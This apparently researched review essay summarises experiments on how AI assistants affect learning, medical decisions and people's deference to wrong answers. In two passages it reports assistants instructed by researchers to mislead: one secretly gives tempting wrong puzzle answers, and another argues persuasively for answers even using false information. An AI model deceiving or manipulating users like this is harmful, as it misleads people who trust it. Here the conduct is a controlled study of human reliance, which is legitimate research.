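Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, varied how much of the note-taking the AI did. They recruited 30 University of Michigan students who found note-taking difficult. Each student watched three roughly nine-minute lectures about LLMs, using a different version of a note-taking program for each.

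One version showed a transcript of the lecture. Another added a short summary about every 15 seconds, and the most automated version produced a block of structured notes every minute or two. GPT-4o wrote the summaries and structured notes, and the researchers checked them for accuracy. Students could drag any of this text into their own notes, edit it or ignore it. After each lecture they answered five questions from memory, then revised their answers with their notes open.

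| | Transcript | Short summaries | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from memory | 11.9 | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| Average score after revising with notes | 13.3 | 15.3 | 12.1 |
| Average words in the finished notes | 144 | 170 | 301 |
| Share of inserted AI passages that students edited | 26% | 40% | 8% |

Students scored best with the short summaries and worst with the structured notes. Their final notes were nearly twice as long with the structured notes as with the summaries, but they still scored lower when they could consult those notes. One student had expected the structured notes to help but "couldn't remember where it is" when looking for an answer. Another admitted to "zoning out" during the lecture.

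Students still liked the most automated version best, mainly because it was easy to use. They enjoyed reading its notes more than the transcript and were more interested in using it again. As with the English pupils, their preferences did not reliably show how much they learned.

The gap between the summaries and structured notes is about d = 1.15, which is very large for a small change in software. Effects this large in small experiments often shrink when other researchers repeat the experiments. The structured notes also arrived later and in bigger blocks, so students may have struggled to match them to the lecture, which was already covering later material. That problem would come from the timing and layout of the notes more than from automation.

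Chen and colleagues did not test a version without AI, because they reasoned that students could ignore the AI text. Many did. Ten students wrote all their own notes in the structured version, and 19 did in the transcript version. But students who choose to ignore a tool differ from students who never had it, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether the summaries would work better than an ordinary notepad.

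### AI answers and web search

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tool with a search engine on a simple decision. Participants imagined running a delivery service and chose between two cars five times. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length.

One group used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, and the other used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered single questions but could not hold a conversation. People with the AI tool finished faster, made fewer but more complex queries and were more satisfied. When the AI's information was correct, the two groups' decisions were about equally accurate.

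For the last choice, the researchers picked a car that the model tended to get wrong. It often reported the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task asked for the space with the seats folded down. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose car A has 90 cubic feet of space and is 190 inches long, while car B has 75 cubic feet and is 180 inches long:

car A: 90 ÷ 190 ≈ 0.47  
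car B: 75 ÷ 180 ≈ 0.42

Car A is better, but if the tool wrongly gives its space as 45 cubic feet, its ratio falls to about 0.24 and car B looks clearly better. The division is correct, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. In this last task, people using the AI tool relied too much on the wrong information. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured the parts of an answer that might be unreliable, which helped people spot errors and make more accurate decisions.

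Reaching the same accuracy in less time clearly benefits someone who only needs to choose a car. But these experiments measured only how people performed with assistance, so they can't show how well people understood what they had looked up.

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments on more open-ended learning, with 10,462 participants. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of them. In one, 1,104 people researched how to plant a vegetable garden with either ChatGPT or Google, then wrote advice as if to a friend who wanted to plant one.

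Across the experiments, people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning than people who searched the web, and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less time and thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and varied less from person to person.

Melumad and Yun tested whether web searchers learned more deeply because they found better information. They gave 1,979 people the same findings, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary, and the summary still led to shallower learning. The same happened in another experiment where everyone used Google, but some saw ordinary search results and others saw its AI Overview, a summary that appears with the results. Adding live web links to the summaries did not remove the difference either.

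The researchers also had 1,501 people evaluate advice without telling them how its writers had learned about the subject. These readers found advice based on AI summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web searches, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

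This is good evidence that the format of information affects what people write afterwards, but weaker evidence about what they understood, because short, conventional advice about growing tomatoes may be correct. Hedrih also points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Someone advising a real friend might read more than the summary.

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, used a task closer to the city employee's. They had 91 university students research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) or Google, then make and justify a recommendation. ChatGPT reduced the students' mental effort but also the depth of their inquiry. The study extends the pattern to weighing evidence on a disputed question, although it too used an old model.

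### Eight days of learning with ChatGPT or Google

The experiment in *Learning by Chatting?* lasted longer and took place in people's everyday lives. The researchers assigned 40 people to ChatGPT and 40 to Google, and asked them to spend at least ten minutes a day learning about nutrition and meal planning. Google users added "-ai" to their searches to remove the AI summaries. Everyone kept a diary for eight days and then took a knowledge test.

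Only 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users completed the study. The others dropped out, or the researchers removed them for poor diary entries. The two groups may therefore have differed by the end, even though participants were assigned to them at random.

ChatGPT users averaged 11.6 out of 17 points and Google users 12.9. The difference is about d = 0.55, with a plausible range of roughly −0.15 to 1.25, which includes zero. The paper's p-value of 0.069 corresponds to a one-sided test, which counts only differences in one direction. The more usual two-sided test gives about 0.14. The result is consistent with the other search experiments but would be weak evidence by itself.

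The groups differed more clearly on two questions that required people to apply or evaluate what they had learned. On the first, which involved interpreting a nutrition label, 64% of ChatGPT users and 62% of Google users were right before the study, and 57% and 95% were right afterwards. On the second, which compared animal and plant protein, 21% of ChatGPT users and 57% of Google users were right. But the researchers tested nine multiple-choice questions separately, and neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

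The diaries contain some clues about the label question. ChatGPT users complained that they had not seen real labels, and one planned to look for some on Google. Others wanted to learn the principles behind meal planning but got help with the planning itself. One asked how much of each main nutrient a balanced meal should contain, received a meal plan and then accepted the offer of a shopping list.

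The groups also looked for information differently:

| Behaviour described in the diary | ChatGPT entries | Google entries |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a narrow or personal question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsed without a specific question | 9% | 44% |
| Chose information by the credibility of its source | 0% | 31% |
| Checked information against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Took away a product such as a meal plan or shopping list | 47% | 6% |

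Someone who asks an AI assistant for a diet suited to their height and weight may get a more useful answer than someone who uses a search engine to find general guidelines. But the person using the assistant is less likely to come across something they hadn't thought to ask about. That also matters to an employee who doesn't yet know why two traffic studies disagree. The experiment did not test whether any of these behaviours caused the differences in scores.

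### The MIT essay study

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a much-discussed MIT Media Lab experiment, Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. Each group had 18 people, who used the same tool for three sessions while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). In a fourth session, 18 participants switched from ChatGPT to no tool or the reverse, which bears on the separate question of whether using an assistant weakens people's own ability.

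Kosmyna and colleagues reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly signals from different parts of the brain are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. *PAUSE* (2026) recounts that the researchers called the apparent drawback "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise serious problems with the study. They calculate that a design like this would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses on the brain recordings without explaining how they selected them. With that many tests, some will produce striking results by chance unless researchers correct for it, and Kosmyna and colleagues' paper does not make clear how consistently they did so.

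The recordings are also more mixed than the headline result. In some frequency bands, the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search group, and in one band it even had more significant connections than the group with no tool. Stanković and colleagues add that weaker connectivity could reflect changes in attention, strategy or motivation, so it does not prove that people were thinking less.

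The quoting result is easier to interpret, but it is limited evidence about understanding. People find it harder to quote a sentence they did not write, and someone can explain an argument well without remembering its exact wording. The researchers also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test of understanding, but did not report the results. Participants who felt less ownership may also have been right about who wrote the essay.

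In the study, people who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people who used no tool. This fits the idea that ready-made text, rather than outside help in general, made the difference, but with only 18 people in each group, the evidence is weak.

### Why some reviews are more favourable to AI

Other research links LLMs to better learning. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that found moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 studies of LLM learning aids, with 955 participants, and finds a knowledge gain of 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94).

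The review rates the certainty of that estimate as very low, and results varied widely between studies. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −0.81 to 1.88, so a similar tool could help a great deal in one course and do harm in another.

These findings do not necessarily conflict with the experiments on notes and search, because the comparison groups differ. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which people watched educational videos. Those who also received AI-generated summaries or mind maps did better on an immediate test than those who received neither. A summary can be better than no summary but worse than writing notes, which is consistent with Kreijkes and colleagues' experiment.

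The kind of test matters too. Kreijkes and colleagues warn that several studies in an earlier review let students use an LLM during the assessment. Those studies therefore measure only how well students perform with an LLM's help.

### Why would a ready-made summary teach people less?

The usual explanation is that notes and search engines leave more of the thinking to the reader. Suppose the city employee takes notes on the two traffic studies. They can't write down everything, so they choose each study's estimate of the fall in traffic and the types of vehicle it counted. They put these points in their own words, which is hard to do without understanding them. With both sets of notes on one page, they may notice that only one study counted delivery vans.

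Using a search engine takes similar work, because the reader has to choose which pages to open, decide which ones to trust and combine the information in them. An assistant might instead answer that "the estimates differ because only one study includes delivery vans". The reader then has the correct explanation without having selected, rephrased or connected anything.

Kreijkes and colleagues relate this to a long-standing theory that people remember information better when they think about its meaning and link it to what they already know. Their findings on copying fit the theory. Many pupils who had both the chatbot and notes filled their notepads with the chatbot's words, and the combination helped much less than notes alone. But they did not test whether the pupils who copied most learned least.

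Chen and colleagues' experiment offers more direct support. The lectures took the same time in every condition, and students edited the AI's text most in the version that gave the best scores. But more work did not always mean more learning, since the transcript left students the most to do and did not beat the summaries. Students found the transcript much harder to read, so they may have spent their effort deciphering it instead of thinking about the lecture. An aid that removes that kind of effort could improve learning.

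A simpler explanation is that people learn less from AI answers because they spend less time on them. This fits much of Melumad and Yun's evidence, since the people who read summaries also stopped sooner. The two explanations are hard to separate because a ready-made summary leaves people less to do, which gives them a reason to stop sooner. An experiment would have to hold study time constant to tell them apart.

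Kreijkes and colleagues came closer to doing this. Pupils had to spend at least ten minutes on each passage, and they worked for only 1 to 1.5 minutes longer when they took notes. Adjusting for time did not change the results, and pupils who spent longer did not score significantly higher. But pupils using the chatbot spent some of their time on things other than the passage. About 10% of their messages were off topic, and many others asked for background that the passage did not contain. Note-takers may have learned more about the passage partly because they had nothing else to look at.

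Differences in content probably matter too. A person who has never seen a real nutrition label will struggle to interpret one, however much they have thought about nutrition. A better assistant could fix this by showing examples. Content may account for much of the difference on the label question, but Melumad and Yun's experiment with identical findings suggests that it is not the whole explanation.

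If people learn less because a summary selects and connects the ideas for them, a more accurate model won't fix that. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, students learned least with the structured notes, even though those notes had passed an accuracy check.

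## Do doctors and patients decide better with an AI assistant than with ordinary references?

The experiments on notes and search mostly tested what people had learned. A doctor choosing a treatment has the more urgent aim of getting this patient's care right with whatever help is available. Medicine also has the clearest trials comparing AI assistants with the tools people already use. Several also tested the model alone, which shows how closely its users match its accuracy.

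### Diagnosis and treatment decisions

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 US doctors in late 2023. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference work UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

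For each case, doctors filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their choice of the most likely one, and proposed next steps. A doctor who suspected a blood clot in the lung, for example, might list a recent long flight as evidence for it and a normal oxygen level as evidence against. Two graders scored each grid without knowing which group the doctor was in. Doctors could earn up to 12 points for the evidence but only 2 for the final diagnosis, so a doctor who guessed the disease but couldn't justify it scored badly.

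Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the plausible range for the effect was from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, based on only three attempts at the six cases. Its estimated lead over the doctors who didn't use it was 16 points, with a wide plausible range of 2 to 30.

Goh and colleagues suggest that access to a better reasoner helped so little partly because of how the doctors prompted it. The researchers had refined their own prompt repeatedly, whereas 29 of the 50 doctors used LLMs less than once a month or had never used one. The evidence for this explanation is weak. More frequent users gained an estimated 5 points from GPT-4, but the range was −7 to 16. Good prompting may also take little skill. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized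 controlled trial*, many doctors simply pasted the written case or the question into ChatGPT.

Doctors may instead have seen good suggestions and set them aside. A trainee GP in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study from Germany, said of using LLMs, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." That attitude is sensible if an LLM is unreliable, but if it is usually right, doctors lose the benefit of its advice. Goh and colleagues' trial can't settle which explanation is correct. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* points out that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.

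The same research group found a clearer benefit in a trial of treatment decisions, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. These decisions often have no single right answer. When a scan happens to show a lump in someone's lung, the best plan may be an immediate biopsy, a later scan or no procedure, depending on the patient's health, their wishes and whether they are likely to come back. The 92 doctors received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers. Again, all of them had their usual resources, and half also had GPT-4.

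Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), or about 0.4 standard deviations. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. These scores look low because the scoring guides gave credit for every answer that an expert panel considered reasonable. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that 40% is neither a pass nor a fail.

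The scoring may have favoured the assistant, because longer answers tended to earn more points and wrong answers lost no points. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). Reviewers found that about the same share of answers could cause severe harm in both groups, 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without.

Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The benefit was still 5.4 points after adjusting for time, but the researchers could not rule out that the assistant helped partly by making doctors slow down. They propose adding a group of doctors who are told to pause and consider other factors without an LLM. This would come close to comparing an AI assistant with a simple written prompt, a comparison that is still missing.

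In the second trial, GPT-4 improved doctors' scores by about 12 points on diagnostic questions and 6 on treatment questions, so the two trials together don't show that assistants help with treatment but not with diagnosis. Their overall estimates differ by 4.5 points, but chance could explain that difference, since its plausible range is roughly −3 to 12. Although the trials used different scoring scales, both results are compatible with a true benefit of about 3 to 8 points.

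### Which doctors gain most?

Doctors' training and working conditions vary much more between countries than within these US trials. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* reports a trial of 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, half of whom had access to GPT-4o. The control group worked without AI, according to the trial's registration, *The big unknown*. A second paper, *How Large Language Models Can Affect Clinical Reasoning*, breaks down the results by stage of the consultation:

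| Gain in score with GPT-4o | Kenya | Indonesia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.0% | 10.7% | 7.2% |
| Gathering information | 17.1% | 10.7% | 11.9% |
| Diagnosis | 15.1% | 7.9% | 1.4% (not significant) |
| Treatment and follow-up | 27.3% | 15.7% | 12.3% |

The Dutch doctors gained almost nothing on diagnosis, much like the US doctors in Goh and colleagues' first trial. The Dutch doctors may already have been good at recognising the common conditions in the cases, leaving the assistant little to add. The Kenyan doctors gained most, and the gap between the two countries shrank. But the trial can't separate the effect of doctors' training from that of other differences between the countries.

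An assistant does not always bring weaker doctors up to the level of stronger ones. In Indonesia, scores were more spread out with GPT-4o, and some doctors without access did better than some who had it. Doctors who used it more gained more, but they may also have differed from other doctors in ways that affected their scores.

For treatment decisions, the benefit was also smaller on the more demanding cases, by 12 points in Kenya and 14 in Indonesia.

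But assistants can help a lot with some difficult cases. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, 77.5% of top diagnoses were correct with an LLM and 32.4% without one. For a patient with granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with an LLM made the correct diagnosis, and none of the control group did.

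A case can be difficult because the person lacks knowledge or because they have to weigh many considerations. The students probably lacked knowledge, and the LLM could name a disease they would not have thought of, as Kämmer and colleagues' diagnostic checklist did when it contained the right answer. A hard treatment decision is more likely to involve competing risks. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, similarly expects AI to help most when it fills gaps in knowledge or helps doctors choose between competing diagnoses, but found no study that tested this directly.

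### What gets lost in the conversation

People without medical training have the largest gaps in medical knowledge, so they might have the most to gain from an AI assistant. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs help them, using 1,298 participants in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

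One group used GPT-4o, another used Meta's Llama 3, and a third used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service website.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
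| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in at most about 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If participants with a model were right a third of the time, the control group would have been right about 47% of the time. The groups using a model chose the right level of care at most about 44% of the time, and none differed significantly from the control group on this measure.

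The first drop in the table is in how often the models named a relevant condition. They nearly always did so when given the whole scenario, but in only about two thirds to three quarters of conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which did little to prompt the model to suggest other causes.

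To describe a problem well, a person has to know which details matter, and people often need help with that. For example, the city employee might ask an assistant why two traffic estimates differ without mentioning that only one study counted delivery vans. The models often did not ask about missing details, as a doctor would.

The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models' replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants gave as their answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the suggestions.

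The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Part of the gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched a list drawn up by doctors, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Choosing the level of care is a fairer comparison because it allows only one answer. GPT-4o and Command R+ still did significantly better alone than with users, but Llama 3's lead could be due to chance.

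Testing models on simulated patients would have understated the problem. When Bean and colleagues had an LLM play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. The simulated patients' results also only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

The participants used 2024 models, and no comparable published trial seems to have tested a late-2026 model with members of the public. A newer product may not solve the problem. Mount Sinai researchers found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, missed some of the most serious cases that needed referral, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*.

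### Has the gap narrowed with newer models?

The best recent evidence comes from a trial with GPT-5, which is much stronger than GPT-4 but was more than a year old by late 2026. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, worked through difficult kidney cases. Doctors in the AI group answered each case, saw a ready-made suggestion from GPT-5 and could then change their answer. The control group had no AI or other resources.

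The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 57.5% of cases with GPT-5 and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. One way to compare this with the earlier trials is to ask how much of the model's lead over unassisted doctors reached the doctors who used it:

share = (doctors with AI − doctors without AI) ÷ (model alone − doctors without AI)

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | Model alone | Share |
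|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Treatment decisions, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Kidney diagnosis, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The shares are rough, and the 91% is especially uncertain because GPT-4's own lead over the control group in that trial was not statistically significant. Better models do not appear to have closed the gap. Doctors trailed GPT-4 by 16 points in the first diagnosis trial and GPT-5 by about 20 points in the kidney trial. Doctors working with AI also performed between unassisted doctors and the AI alone when Everett, Bunning and colleagues had doctors and a customised GPT-4 assess cases independently before comparing their answers.

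The kidney trial helps separate the two explanations for Goh and colleagues' result. The doctors did not have to write a prompt, so poor prompting cannot explain why they fell short of GPT-5. In 178 cases, a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctor corrected the answer in 85 of these cases (48%) but did not adopt the right diagnosis in the other 93, even though it was on the screen.

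The doctors' first answers were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the control group, perhaps because the doctors put less effort into answers they knew they could revise. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the benefit than the rise from 25.4% to 57.5%. It may still overstate the advantage over ordinary references, because the control group had no references.

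Sánchez's review, published in October 2026, concluded from Goh and colleagues' first trial alone that AI had not improved doctors' open-ended diagnosis. The kidney trial suggests the opposite, as does a trial in Pakistan, where doctors scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without one. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that a course in using AI contributed to the large gain in Pakistan. That is plausible, but *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that all 60 doctors in the trial had AI training. Without an untrained group, the trial can't show how much the training helped.

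The same pattern appears outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments in many fields. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations.

Before a written case reaches the model, somebody has examined the patient, ordered tests and decided which findings to include. A model's higher score on such cases therefore does not mean that it could replace the doctor. The conversations in Bean and colleagues' study show how much accuracy a model can lose when nobody has done that work.

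### Tools that check without being asked

If people struggle to ask the right question, software could check their work automatically, as it already does in breast screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which specialists read scans with help from AI, though not a chat assistant. They detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two specialists read the scans in the standard way.

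Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, has tried an LLM tool called AI Consult, which reviews the patient's record as clinicians write it and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had it.

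*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. The control group used the same electronic records without the LLM. Expert reviewers judged the notes of clinicians with the LLM to be better, and the odds that these clinicians had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high as in the control group. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan were higher by about as much.

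Patients' health did not measurably improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the tool was associated with about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the range was from 13 fewer to one more. Most patients recover from minor illnesses whatever the clinician does, so even better decisions would be hard to detect from treatment failures. The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care.

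Clinicians often left good advice unused here too. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had given its most serious warning, and judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged the clinician's decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 72% of cases. With an automatic check, clinicians don't need to know what to ask, but they still have to recognise when the advice is right.

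## When do people accept an assistant's answer without checking it?

The Kenyan clinicians often did not act on good advice. People also make the opposite mistake of accepting bad advice. Researchers can measure how often this happens by secretly making an assistant give wrong answers some of the time.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments of this kind with 1,372 people. Each person tried seven puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Shaw and Nave used reworded puzzles, which made it harder for people to recall a solution.

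Participants could open a chat window with GPT-4o whenever they liked and were free to ignore its answers. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, 238 people had the assistant and 121 did not. Those without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

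The 79.8% figure overstates how gullible people were, because it also counts someone who works out "10 cents" alone and then sees the assistant agree. Shaw and Nave's measure of cognitive surrender has the same problem. Across the three experiments, they classified 73.2% of consultations with a wrong assistant as surrender because the person gave the assistant's answer, which doesn't show how hard the person thought about it.

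The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because it measures the effect of the wrong answers. Accuracy fell 14.3 points across all puzzles, but people consulted the assistant on only 52.8% of those where it was wrong. If the assistant made no difference on the rest, accuracy fell by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points, where people consulted it. So about one in four consultations with a wrong assistant turned a right answer into a wrong one.

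Access to the assistant also raised people's average self-rated confidence from 65.3% to 77.0% (g = 0.54). Their accuracy rose about half as much, from 45.8% to roughly 51%, because the assistant was wrong about half the time. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which appeared even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

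### Time pressure, payment and feedback

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On one randomly placed puzzle without the assistant, the deadline cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the deadline, people who consulted the assistant at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right, more than the 46.9% solved with neither a deadline nor the assistant. When it was wrong, they solved 12.1%.

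These participants did not copy the assistant more when they were in a hurry. They consulted it on 49.9% of puzzles with the deadline and 53.9% without it, and they followed its wrong answers at similar rates (72.3% and 74.6%). Their accuracy fell under the deadline partly because Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out.

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious. But they still followed most of the wrong answers. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback helped, because the same people got both.

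People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often. Those who did better on a short reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were more accurate when the assistant was wrong. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching someone to distrust AI would improve their answers.

### Is following the assistant a mistake?

Participants in these experiments had little reason to expect the assistant to be wrong half the time. Deferring can be sensible even when it occasionally leads to an error, as Fok and Weld showed with their example of a highly accurate AI. Shaw and Nave agree that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

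Their own figures show how accurate an assistant has to be before access to it pays. In the first experiment, a right assistant added 25.2 points to people's accuracy and a wrong one took away 14.3. If the assistant is right with probability p, access to it helps on average when:

25.2p > 14.3(1 − p)

This is true when p is above 14.3 ÷ 39.5, or about 36%. The paper's abstract rounds the two effects to 25 and 15 points, which gives 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5%. By either calculation, even an assistant that is right half the time is worth having, at least for these puzzles.

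An assistant could help people even when it was less accurate than they were, because they used some judgment about when to rely on it. Someone who copied every answer would gain only if the assistant's accuracy exceeded their own, which averaged 45.8%. The actual threshold was lower because people left the assistant alone on nearly half of the puzzles and rejected some of its wrong answers.

The threshold also depends on how well people do by themselves:

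| Experiment | Correct without the assistant | Correct when it was right | Correct when it was wrong | Accuracy it needs to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People who received payment and feedback solved more puzzles alone, so they had less to gain when the assistant was right and more to lose when it was wrong. An assistant that was right half the time no longer helped them. They solved 63.3% of puzzles with it and 64.2% without it. Likewise, a transport economist would need a more accurate assistant than the city employee does.

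The sum treats every error as equally serious, which is reasonable for puzzles but not for most analytical work. Suppose the employee saves five minutes by accepting a figure without opening the document it came from, but a wrong figure in the final memo costs ten hours of corrections. The assistant must then be right more than 600 ÷ 605, or 99.2%, of the time. At 98%, the employee would lose an average of about seven minutes per figure:

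(0.02 × 600) − (0.98 × 5) = 7.1 minutes

The employee could reasonably open the source for the few figures that the recommendation depends on and accept the rest without checking.

The sum also includes only the puzzles people solved with the assistant available, so it leaves out any effect on how well they could solve the next puzzle without it.

The experiments don't show that people who defer to an assistant are reasoning badly. But people who defer sensibly should adjust when the evidence changes. In the third experiment, people could see after every puzzle whether they had been right, and they still followed 57.7% of the assistant's wrong answers. Seven puzzles may have been too few for them to learn how unreliable the assistant was.

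### Do people learn to distrust a bad assistant?

No other team seems to have published a direct replication of these experiments, although Shaw and Nave repeated the first one online with 81 people and found the same pattern. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent test and examines what happens when people deal with the same assistant several times.

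In the first of their four experiments, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers had told it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, even if it had to give false information. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Students learned the correct answer after each of these conversations. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the student's original answer.

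After four conversations with an assistant that had always been right, 95% of students adopted its answer in the fifth. The figure was 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. About 40% would have switched by chance, because the researchers had picked questions that students were very unsure about. So students learned from the assistant's record, but even an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row had some influence.

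The students had noticed that the always-wrong assistant was unreliable. They rated how often it made incorrect statements at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the always-right one. Knowing that an assistant is unreliable may not protect people much when they have no firm view of their own. In the fourth conversation, about a question the students had felt sure about, the always-wrong assistant persuaded only 35% of those it disagreed with.

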